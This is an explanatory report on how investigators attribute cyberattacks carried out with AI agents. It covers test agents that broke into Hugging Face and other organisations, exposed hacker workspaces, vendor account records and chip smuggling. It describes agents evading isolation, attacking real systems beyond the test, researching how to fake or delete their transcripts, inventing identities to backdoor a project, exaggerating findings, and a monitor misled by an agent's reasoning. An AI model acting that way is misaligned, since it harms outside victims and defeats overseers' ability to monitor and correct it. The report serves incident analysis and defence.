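The storage account was better evidence, though not conclusive. The agents had found its login in a public archive of leaked text, where another intruder could have found it too. But for the match to be a coincidence, two unrelated intruders would have had to choose the same account and use it in attacks on the same company at about the same time. If both investigations had found only the same popular file-sharing site, the match would have been very weak evidence.

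Those matches showed that the companies were probably dealing with the same intruder. The server name was the piece of Hugging Face's evidence that pointed to OpenAI. An attacker who knew such a name could plant it as a false flag. OpenAI's report does not explain where in Hugging Face's records the name appeared, so it is hard to judge how easy it would have been to plant.

Some evidence also counted against a match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies' first accounts of the attack differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The technical report later resolved most of this difference by reporting that the agents had used stolen credentials and malicious datasets in the same attack.

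All the matches would also fit an outsider who had broken into OpenAI's server and attacked Hugging Face from there, much as the agents used the sandbox at Modal. OpenAI could rule this out because its test records contained the agents' commands and reasoning, but Hugging Face had no access to those records.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and 700 of those joined the attack. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of what happened between 17 and 20 July relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. However, Hugging Face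 took part in the conversations on those dates and could have disputed a false account.

Test records are not fully reliable evidence either. The agents researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the test's scoring program would check them for cheating. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors use.

Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked.

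### Whether Hugging Face could have named OpenAI alone

Hugging Face had seen the server name by 20 July, but OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed it. Hugging Face might have seen the name days earlier without recognising its importance, or found it only when OpenAI's message prompted a new search. The exchange on 17 July is slight evidence for a late discovery, because Hugging Face could have asked about the server then if it had already connected it to OpenAI, and OpenAI's report mentions no such question. But Hugging Face had just gone to the police and might not have wanted to alert a suspect.

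The date helps show whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI on its own. The match is equally strong whatever the date, as long as the name was already in the records of the attack when OpenAI called.

Even an early sighting would probably have made OpenAI only a suspect, because Hugging Face already knew that the intruder had hijacked one innocent party's machine, and OpenAI's server might have been another. The choice of target was another useful clue. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. This suggested someone who tests AI models, but several developers do that, including Anthropic, which uses CyberGym. Together, the target and the server name would have justified a call to OpenAI, whose staff could then have searched their records.

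The police might have got further by demanding records from Modal and the other services, but each service would have held only a small part of the trail.

Identifying the model would have helped less. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack, so it could not have been on an outside classifier's list. A classifier might have picked GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but OpenAI's customers also use versions of that model. Chocron and colleagues propose that a vendor search its logs for a planted phrase. This could also have failed if OpenAI had searched only its customers' accounts, because the agents were running in an internal test.

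### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, but some of its staff had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated test used six Hugging Face tokens belonging to other people to create a repository and set up a relay on the website, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

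An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the server they were using to exchange messages. Responders then discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of the server, took it offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's report, incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate what the messages between agents meant.

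OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led it to act sooner. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. While Hugging Face was trying to decode the intruder's traffic, OpenAI had a readable record of the same attack, but nobody was looking for it.

### Other developers search their records

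OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. Claude had internet access, although its instructions said it did not, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

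Anthropic knew who the operator was but had to find the victims. It notified Irregular and tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they had not been looking for a culprit. Without Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, these two organisations might never have learned of the intrusions.

The first search missed a case because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic also found that one type of automated monitor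 would have missed the worst case, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. An operator's assurance that it has checked its logs is therefore worth little unless the operator also explains which logs it checked and how.

Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, Fortune (2026) reported, and the model had exploited a security flaw. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company's own review found several such cases. Anthropic had alerted Irregular nine days before Meta's announcement, so Meta may well have learned of its case through that review, although it could also have found the evidence in its own records.

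Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also had an incident during Irregular's testing. The Record reports that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. A victim who traced an intrusion to one of Irregular's test environments would still have had to ask whose model was running there.

In another case, Anthropic had developed the agent, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent spent 34 hours trying to add malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It invented identities and used a second account to vouch for the first. Somebody who recognised Claude's writing might have blamed Anthropic, while tracing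 the accounts to AISI might have led them to conclude that the British government was sabotaging software. AISI had not told the agent to target the project. The agent had wrongly linked the project to the exercise because of a matching keyword.

### When nobody gave the order

Many of the usual ways to find a hidden operator assume that a person planned the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered or planned the attack on Hugging Face, so there was no order to intercept and no plan for an informant to describe. Until 20 July, OpenAI could have sincerely denied involvement, so a denial would have been weak evidence of innocence.

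The most useful evidence is then the operator's record of what its agents did, which a victim normally cannot get without the operator's cooperation or a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and published the results. A company more worried about lawsuits might delete old transcripts or avoid searching them.

OpenAI was the operator even though it did not order the break-in, because it chose the test, disabled the safeguards and could have stopped it. But the lack of an order does affect how people judge the company. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the main federal anti-hacking law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the internet in 1988. One reader replied that prosecutors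 would find intent harder to prove here, because OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The cases also differ because Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it.

Schneier adds that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right, but the evidence would have been no stronger. A Chinese company's server name in the logs would identify a machine and perhaps its operator, but would not show that the company intended the attack, let alone that Beijing ordered it.

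An agent's own explanation cannot settle what it intended either. Anthropic said in July that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, but the company later regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. When its researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Transcripts are therefore better evidence of what an agent did than of why, which is also a reason for caution about the motive that Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face attack.

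## Hacking agents traced through exposed logs and account records

OpenAI's records settled who had attacked Hugging Face, but an operator who attacks on purpose has no reason to hand over such records. Investigators sometimes see part of them anyway, because an agent's files may end up on the open internet, where any researcher can copy them. If the agent uses a commercial model, the vendor also has the operator's prompts and account details. Investigators can usually learn more about what the agent did from its files and more about who was using it from the vendor's records.

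### An agent that exposed its own files

In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on a hacker who gave orders to an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, responded to one order by starting a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. This put the whole workspace online, including lists of targets, logs of the agent's sessions, the command history and the keys to several AI services. Andy Piazza, a research director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the hacker had given the models.

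The hacker used the aliases "knaithe" and "KnYuan". Unit 42 concluded that they belonged to a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, who claims to be a security researcher. It cited the hacker's activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, particularly a project called 1DayNews, which collects announcements of new software flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the useful ones and sends alerts over Telegram.

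The hacker's campaign also relied on DeepSeek and Telegram, which helps connect the GitHub account to the campaign. Unit 42 does not explain how it linked the account to Zhuhai, so that link is harder to judge. GitHub users can enter any location in their profiles, so a city listed there would be fairly weak evidence.

Unit 42 did not link the hacker to a state. The agent's own searches focused on systems in China, while the hacker, working by hand, spent several days on a government body in Malaysia. Most of the activity looked like the work of someone who attacks whatever is vulnerable, though the Malaysian target could suggest spying.

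The hacker tried to hide from Western AI companies by sending requests for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, through another company's proxy service. The hacker sent requests to DeepSeek and Alibaba directly, so those companies probably hold account details that the exposed files lack. They could use the keys in the files to look up the accounts. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign.

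### Seventy transcripts and two dozen control panels

Finding more of an attacker's files does not necessarily identify the operator more precisely. In November 2026, the research group Malbear Labs described Operation Snowball, an agent's attack on a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear had found the attacker's working directory during a routine sweep for exposed folders. The directory held more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Malbear concluded only that the activity was "consistent with a Chinese-origin operator" and did not link it to a state.

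The transcripts contain little about the operator because the agent did nearly all the work. The operator wrote in Chinese, often just "Go on" or "Stop", but also set the range of addresses to attack and put three of the victim's internal machines off limits. Such short messages can establish a language but not much about dialect or writing style. The three machines might be a better lead, because the victim could tell the police what they were and who would have had a reason to avoid them.

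In October, Reuters reported that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating AI agents. Fagerland could watch hackers' agents during the attacks. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries the Reuters report, describes the most active hacker. Starting on 25 September, this hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of over 100 companies.

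The panels revealed much more about the victims than about the hacker. Reuters worked out from the agents' activity that the victims included the equipment makers Deere and Cummins, then contacted the companies. Asking the victims is an important check because agents' reports can be wrong. Anthropic has found that Claude sometimes made up stolen data or exaggerated its findings. But no victim could help much to identify the hacker, whose own instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

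Even the model the hacker used was difficult to identify. Fagerland thought it was probably Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. Claude Code can work with other developers' models, so its name in a log does not show that Claude wrote the answers. The payments may be a better lead. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, and somebody must have paid for them unless the access was stolen.

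### What the clues are worth

All three operators wrote in Chinese. That makes a hacker in China more likely, but Chinese speakers also live in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere. The security company Acronis investigated a campaign that used 12 AI agents against targets in 11 countries and looked like a state-backed group's work. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis attributed it to a single Taiwanese operator.

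An alias is more distinctive than a language. It can connect the hacker to older accounts, which may date from a time when the hacker was less careful. The alias "cpyy", for example, led Nathaniel Hartley to Chen Ping. However, anyone can register a name that somebody else uses on another site, so investigators need more than a matching name.

The choice of model is weak evidence of who the hacker is. Suppose 80% of Chinese-speaking hackers who use agents choose DeepSeek, and 40% of other hackers who use agents do. Finding DeepSeek then doubles the odds that the hacker speaks Chinese. But if investigators already know that the hacker writes in Chinese, the model adds almost nothing to that conclusion. DeepSeek might still help distinguish a hacker in China from one in Singapore, but only if hackers in the two countries choose it at different rates. Unit 42 thinks the hacker it investigated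 picked DeepSeek because it had fewer safety controls than Western models.

Agents have also made working hours weaker evidence of who is responsible than they were in the case against the Chinese army officers indicted in 2014. An agent can work all night, so investigators must look at when the operator sends it messages, and the operator in the Snowball case checked in only occasionally. Even a clear pattern of Beijing office hours would fit Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia, which keep the same time.

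Targets can suggest a motive, but a partial list is easy to misread. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes an operator whose most extensive break-in was at a district government in Beijing. That counts against a Chinese state sponsor, though not conclusively, because a contractor who spies for the state may also steal for private profit. The operator also went after Indonesia's foreign ministry and the historical archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. Someone who knew only about those two targets would reasonably suspect Chinese intelligence.

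### Only the careless ones

Most of these operators came to light through an exposed machine. The Acronis case began with a misconfigured server holding more than 90,000 files. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, studied another Chinese-speaking hacker through an open directory on the hacker's control server. An exposed server also let the Israeli company Gambit Security read 28 chat sessions between a Russian-speaking extortion group called Aur0ra and an AI coding agent. A Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2026) attributes the chats to "one or more" of the group's hackers, so it remained unclear how many people were typing, even with the full text of the chats.

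These cases are therefore a poor guide to who uses hacking agents. If there were 100 criminal operators and 20 state operators, and 20% of the criminals but only 5% of the state operators exposed their files, researchers would find 20 criminals and one state operator. State operators would then make up about 5% of known cases but 17% of all operators. The same problem affects nationality. Many of the published cases involve Chinese speakers, but this could partly reflect which tools they use and how easily a scan can find those tools.

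The published cases also make attribution look easier than it is, because they leave out operators whose files nobody found. Agents may reduce this bias a little by making mistakes their operators would not have made. The hacker in Unit 42's case was fairly careful, emptying folders of attack code after use and turning off some record-keeping, but the agent put everything online anyway.

### What a vendor can see

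A model vendor's own records can help identify an operator who hasn't exposed a server. Customers supply some of these records, such as the account name and the prompts. The vendor observes others, including when each request arrived, which network address it came from and whether the payment went through. Customers can easily invent a name. Changing what the vendor observes takes more effort, although a proxy can disguise an address and a stolen card can cover the bill.

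Prompts can expose an operator. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that an Iranian group, which Google calls MUDDYCOAST, posed as university students to get programming help from Gemini. The code it submitted contained its control servers' addresses and its encryption keys. Google could use these to disrupt the wider campaign, which would not have been possible with only a false name and a throwaway email address.

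Vendors also compare their records with what people post elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals. OpenAI had seen the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups. These posts are good evidence that the users associated with such groups, but they do not establish the users' names or where they lived.

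### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025, Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which it labelled GTG-1002. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating it and banned the accounts as it found them.

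Anthropic did not publish the evidence for that attribution. Much of its report instead supports the conclusion that an AI did most of the work. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical operations, sometimes several per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. That speed is strong evidence of an agent, but it doesn't identify the operator, since an agent could work just as fast for a criminal in any country.

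A few details are consistent with the hackers working for a state. They were well organised, chose targets that would interest an intelligence service, and seem to have passed their access to other teams. But criminals also sell access to one another, and most of the tools were standard open-source programs that anybody could have used.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a large team. For example, Anthropic traced an espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was applying for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

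The Changsha group investigated foreign governments' networks and gathered material that matched the interests of state intelligence, yet Anthropic did not describe it as state-sponsored. So similar targets and good organisation would not have been enough to attribute GTG-1002 to a state. Anthropic's attribution must either depend heavily on evidence it withheld or be weaker than it sounds.

Critics objected that the November report contained no network addresses, domain names, samples of malicious files or extracts from logs. Security companies often publish such details so that others can search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic said in the report that it had notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations where appropriate. These recipients may have been able to check some of the findings, but the public could not. There can be good reasons to withhold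 details, such as protecting victims or not alerting the attackers, but without them readers have to take Anthropic's attribution on trust.

Publishing the addresses would have answered only part of the objection, by helping others confirm that the intrusions happened and that the same group was responsible for several of them. To connect the group to the Chinese state, investigators would also need a link to something they had already traced to the state, such as a server from an earlier campaign. International law applies even stricter tests for state control.

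Anthropic gave outsiders more information to check in a Russian case in the September report. It judged that the group's activity was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. It identified one operator's handle as "JackPoterz", included technical indicators, and noted that Microsoft had described the same hotel wi-fi attacks in July. Other investigators could therefore compare Anthropic's account with Microsoft's independent evidence about the victims.

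### Tracing 24,000 false accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic named three Chinese AI companies that it accused of copying Claude's abilities through distillation (training one model on another's answers). It had used its records to identify rival developers rather than hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it has high confidence in each attribution and describes the evidence as follows.

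| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and technical infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

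Anthropic also used network addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

The average account made only about 670 exchanges, which would not look unusual by itself, so investigators had to group the accounts before they could see the operation. Shared payment methods are useful for this, because a thousand unrelated customers are unlikely to pay with the same few cards. But a shared card does not identify who runs the operation, because the payer may be a reseller with many customers.

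False accounts alone do not prove distillation, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and a Chinese programmer who only wants help with a website may also have to go through a reseller. Anthropic says it distinguished distillation from ordinary use by the huge number of similar prompts, all aimed at a few valuable abilities. That pattern suggests that somebody is training a model, but any of several companies could be doing it.

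The **attribution** to DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore depends mostly on the request data linked to named employees. Anthropic does not say what that data was. A rival could have forged a name typed in by the customer, but a company network address that appeared repeatedly over months would be much harder to explain away. An employee could also have used Claude without the company's approval, although this seems unlikely to account for millions of exchanges through hundreds of accounts.

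Anthropic reports that nearly half the traffic it attributes to MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This shows that the operator was following Anthropic closely, but it does little to distinguish MiniMax from other suspects, since anyone copying Claude would want the latest version. The match with MiniMax's product plans is more specific, but its value as evidence depends on how many other companies were preparing similar products at the time.

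Anthropic said it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published descriptions of the evidence rather than the records themselves. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for American limits on chip exports to China. Its interest is a good reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

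Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible, but it does not confirm that DeepSeek controlled the accounts Anthropic found. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, and its claim may not be fully independent of Anthropic's, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies.

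### Whose requests are they?

Resellers make it risky to attribute everything an account does to one customer. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, it accused seven Chinese companies of further distillation and attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who assigned each account to a single company would have blamed Alibaba for its rivals' requests.

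In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts. DeepSeek did something similar to some users of coding agents. One of those users was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and apparently did not know that the requests were going to an American company.

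If Anthropic had judged that traffic only by its contents, it might have concluded that a Russian agency was using false accounts to reach Claude. The contents came from the Russian user, but DeepSeek had decided to send them to Claude. Relaying can also mislead researchers who find an agent's files. A log may correctly record that the agent sent its requests to DeepSeek, even though Claude produced some of the answers.

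### Stolen keys and private models

A stolen API key can lead investigators to an innocent customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month, running Claude entirely on other people's keys, so the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Stolen keys also give criminals free computing power. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in such cases sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and that underground shops resell the stolen access.

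The vendor still receives the thief's prompts. In the activist's case, Anthropic could establish the language, targets and tools even though the payment details were someone else's. If an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the vendor has no record of its use.

| How the operator gets the model | Where the payment leads | Who outside the operation receives the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | The operator, unless the details are false | The vendor |
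| Reseller | The reseller, who may know the customer | The vendor and the reseller |
| Stolen key | The victim of the theft | The vendor |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | Whoever rented the chips | Normally nobody |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own chips | The seller of the chips | Nobody |

The Acronis case suggests that refusals can push hackers towards models they run themselves. Commercial models helped the Taiwanese operator build the system but repeatedly refused to carry out attacks, so the operator turned to open-weight models running locally, which made more mistakes. Hackers who need the best models therefore still risk leaving records with a vendor, but that risk will become easier to avoid as open-weight models improve.

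### Planted clues

An operator may also plant false evidence. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, a program that disrupted computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Analysts found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers. One clue that seemed especially strong was a hidden header that Microsoft's programming tools add to files, recording which tools the programmer used. The header in part of Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group.

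Kaspersky's researchers found that somebody had copied the header. The header described programming tools from the 1990s, but the code referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist until later. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The British government said the Russians had tried to pass themselves off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

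An exact match would have been excellent evidence if nobody could have copied it. But security researchers already had samples of Lazarus's programs, and a skilled forger could get them too. The forger's mistake was to change one trace but leave another that contradicted it.

In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, a system that used several AI models to find and exploit software flaws without human help. Google found it on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google concluded that a Russian speaker may have developed or operated the system, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not name the operator.

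There is no sign that anyone planted the comments. One of them explained what a set of keys was for, as people do in notes to themselves, and the operator probably did not mean to expose the server. But the operator could have taken the file from a Russian-speaking programmer or asked an AI model to write the comments, so they are better evidence about who wrote the file than about who ran the attacks. Even a Russian-speaking operator might live in Ukraine or Kazakhstan and have nothing to do with the Russian government.

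Such clues are weaker evidence when they are easy to forge, even if they are genuine. Suppose 30% of possible operators speak Russian, and 60% of those would leave Russian comments. If only 3% of other operators would do so, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the comments raise the probability that the operator speaks Russian from 30% to 90%. If AI makes imitation so easy that 15% of the others leave Russian comments, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 63%.

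AI has clearly made some kinds of imitation easier. Help Net Security reports that Google examined a system for running political influence campaigns that prompted models to copy local dialects and slang and to add deliberate typing errors. The same instructions could make a hacker's notes seem to be written by someone from another country. Forgers could also ask an AI to check their work for contradictions like the one in Olympic Destroyer, so they may make fewer such mistakes.

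An account's age is also becoming a less reliable sign that the account is genuine. According to Help Net Security, a contractor was building a system to manage more than 100,000 social media accounts, in which AI models simulated ordinary browsing on new accounts during an "aging" period before the accounts began to post propaganda.

Records that other organisations made before the attack are still hard to fake. Someone trying to invent the Changsha students would have needed a university, a former employer and a prospective employer to hold matching records of people who did not exist. Framing real students would be easier, but the forger would need to know a lot about them and keep their accounts from contradicting the story.

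Secrets are also hard to fake. If a prompt contains an encryption key that unlocks a known group's private messages, the person who wrote the prompt probably had access to the group's tools. An impostor would have to steal the key or find it in a captured copy of the group's software. Investigators who rely on a key like MUDDYCOAST's therefore need to check whether anyone had already published it.

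## Nvidia chips and servers with their labels removed

A hacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no prompts with an AI vendor, but somebody must have sold the hacker the chips. Sales records can therefore be a lead if the chips can still be matched to them. Many owners want to prevent that match. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and most of the chips in the smuggling cases that followed came from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

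Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

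In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about why smuggling is so easy. Chip designers often don't sell directly to the people who use the chips. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and every sale is another chance to divert it.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the SANDKYAN labels

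In December 2025, the Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Part of the case rests on a guilty plea and part on allegations.

Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in bank transfers that originated in China.

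The relabelling allegation comes from a criminal complaint against another man, Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that his associates bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers (people who buy for someone else while posing as the real customer), who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts.

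A third man, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story would get it released.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a single network that smuggled $160 million of chips by relabelling them, among other methods. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the $160 million comes from the documents about Hsu, and prosecutors have not given a figure for the chips that carried the SANDKYAN name. Hsu's plea also doesn't prove the case against Gong or Yuan.

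A judge was due to sentence Hsu in February 2026. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the relabelling as an allegation.

On the day the department announced the operation, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. This does not excuse earlier exports, but an H200 found in China may now have arrived under a licence, so its presence alone is no longer good evidence of smuggling. An investigator also needs to know which sale the chip came from.

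### Supermicro's servers and the dummies

The second case concerns complete servers, and the alleged smugglers included people at the company that built them. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment unsealed in March 2026. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

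Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of them allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, but many news reports treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

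The buyer had to look genuine to Supermicro's compliance staff, who held up some shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought. In August 2025 the auditors counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the warehouse contained dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China.

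Commerce Department officers were due to carry out their own inspection in December. According to EconoTimes, a recording from 18 December shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, although the press had reported the plea in October. He must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Supermicro is not a defendant, and UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads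 guilty in China technology case* reports that an independent review cleared its current senior management of knowing about the scheme.

| Step in the chain | Operation Gatekeeper | Supermicro-linked case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Seller | Not named | Supermicro |
| Buyer on paper | Straw purchasers and intermediaries | Company-1, in Southeast Asia |
| Who removed the markings | Workers at US warehouses | A logistics company |
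| Shipper or route | A Hong Kong logistics company | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia |
| Final user | Not named | Not named |

Most of this chain is still an allegation in both cases, apart from what Hsu and Sun have admitted.

### What gave the smugglers away

The Department of Justice did not explain in either announcement what first made investigators suspicious. The evidence it described came mostly from people and paperwork. The false labels may have delayed the investigators, but they could not hide bank transfers.

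In Gatekeeper, the transfers were the best evidence that the chips had a Chinese buyer. They showed which country the money came from and which accounts to investigate, though the account holder may have been another middleman. The shipping papers helped once investigators knew what was in the boxes, because a false description is hard to explain as a mistake when somebody has also invented a brand.

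In the Supermicro-linked case, prosecutors describe encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to deceive the compliance team. Encryption protects messages in transit, but anyone who obtains a participant's phone can usually read them. The messages prove more than the surveillance footage because they concern where the real servers went, while the footage shows people preparing to deceive an inspector. Sun could now explain both the messages and the footage.

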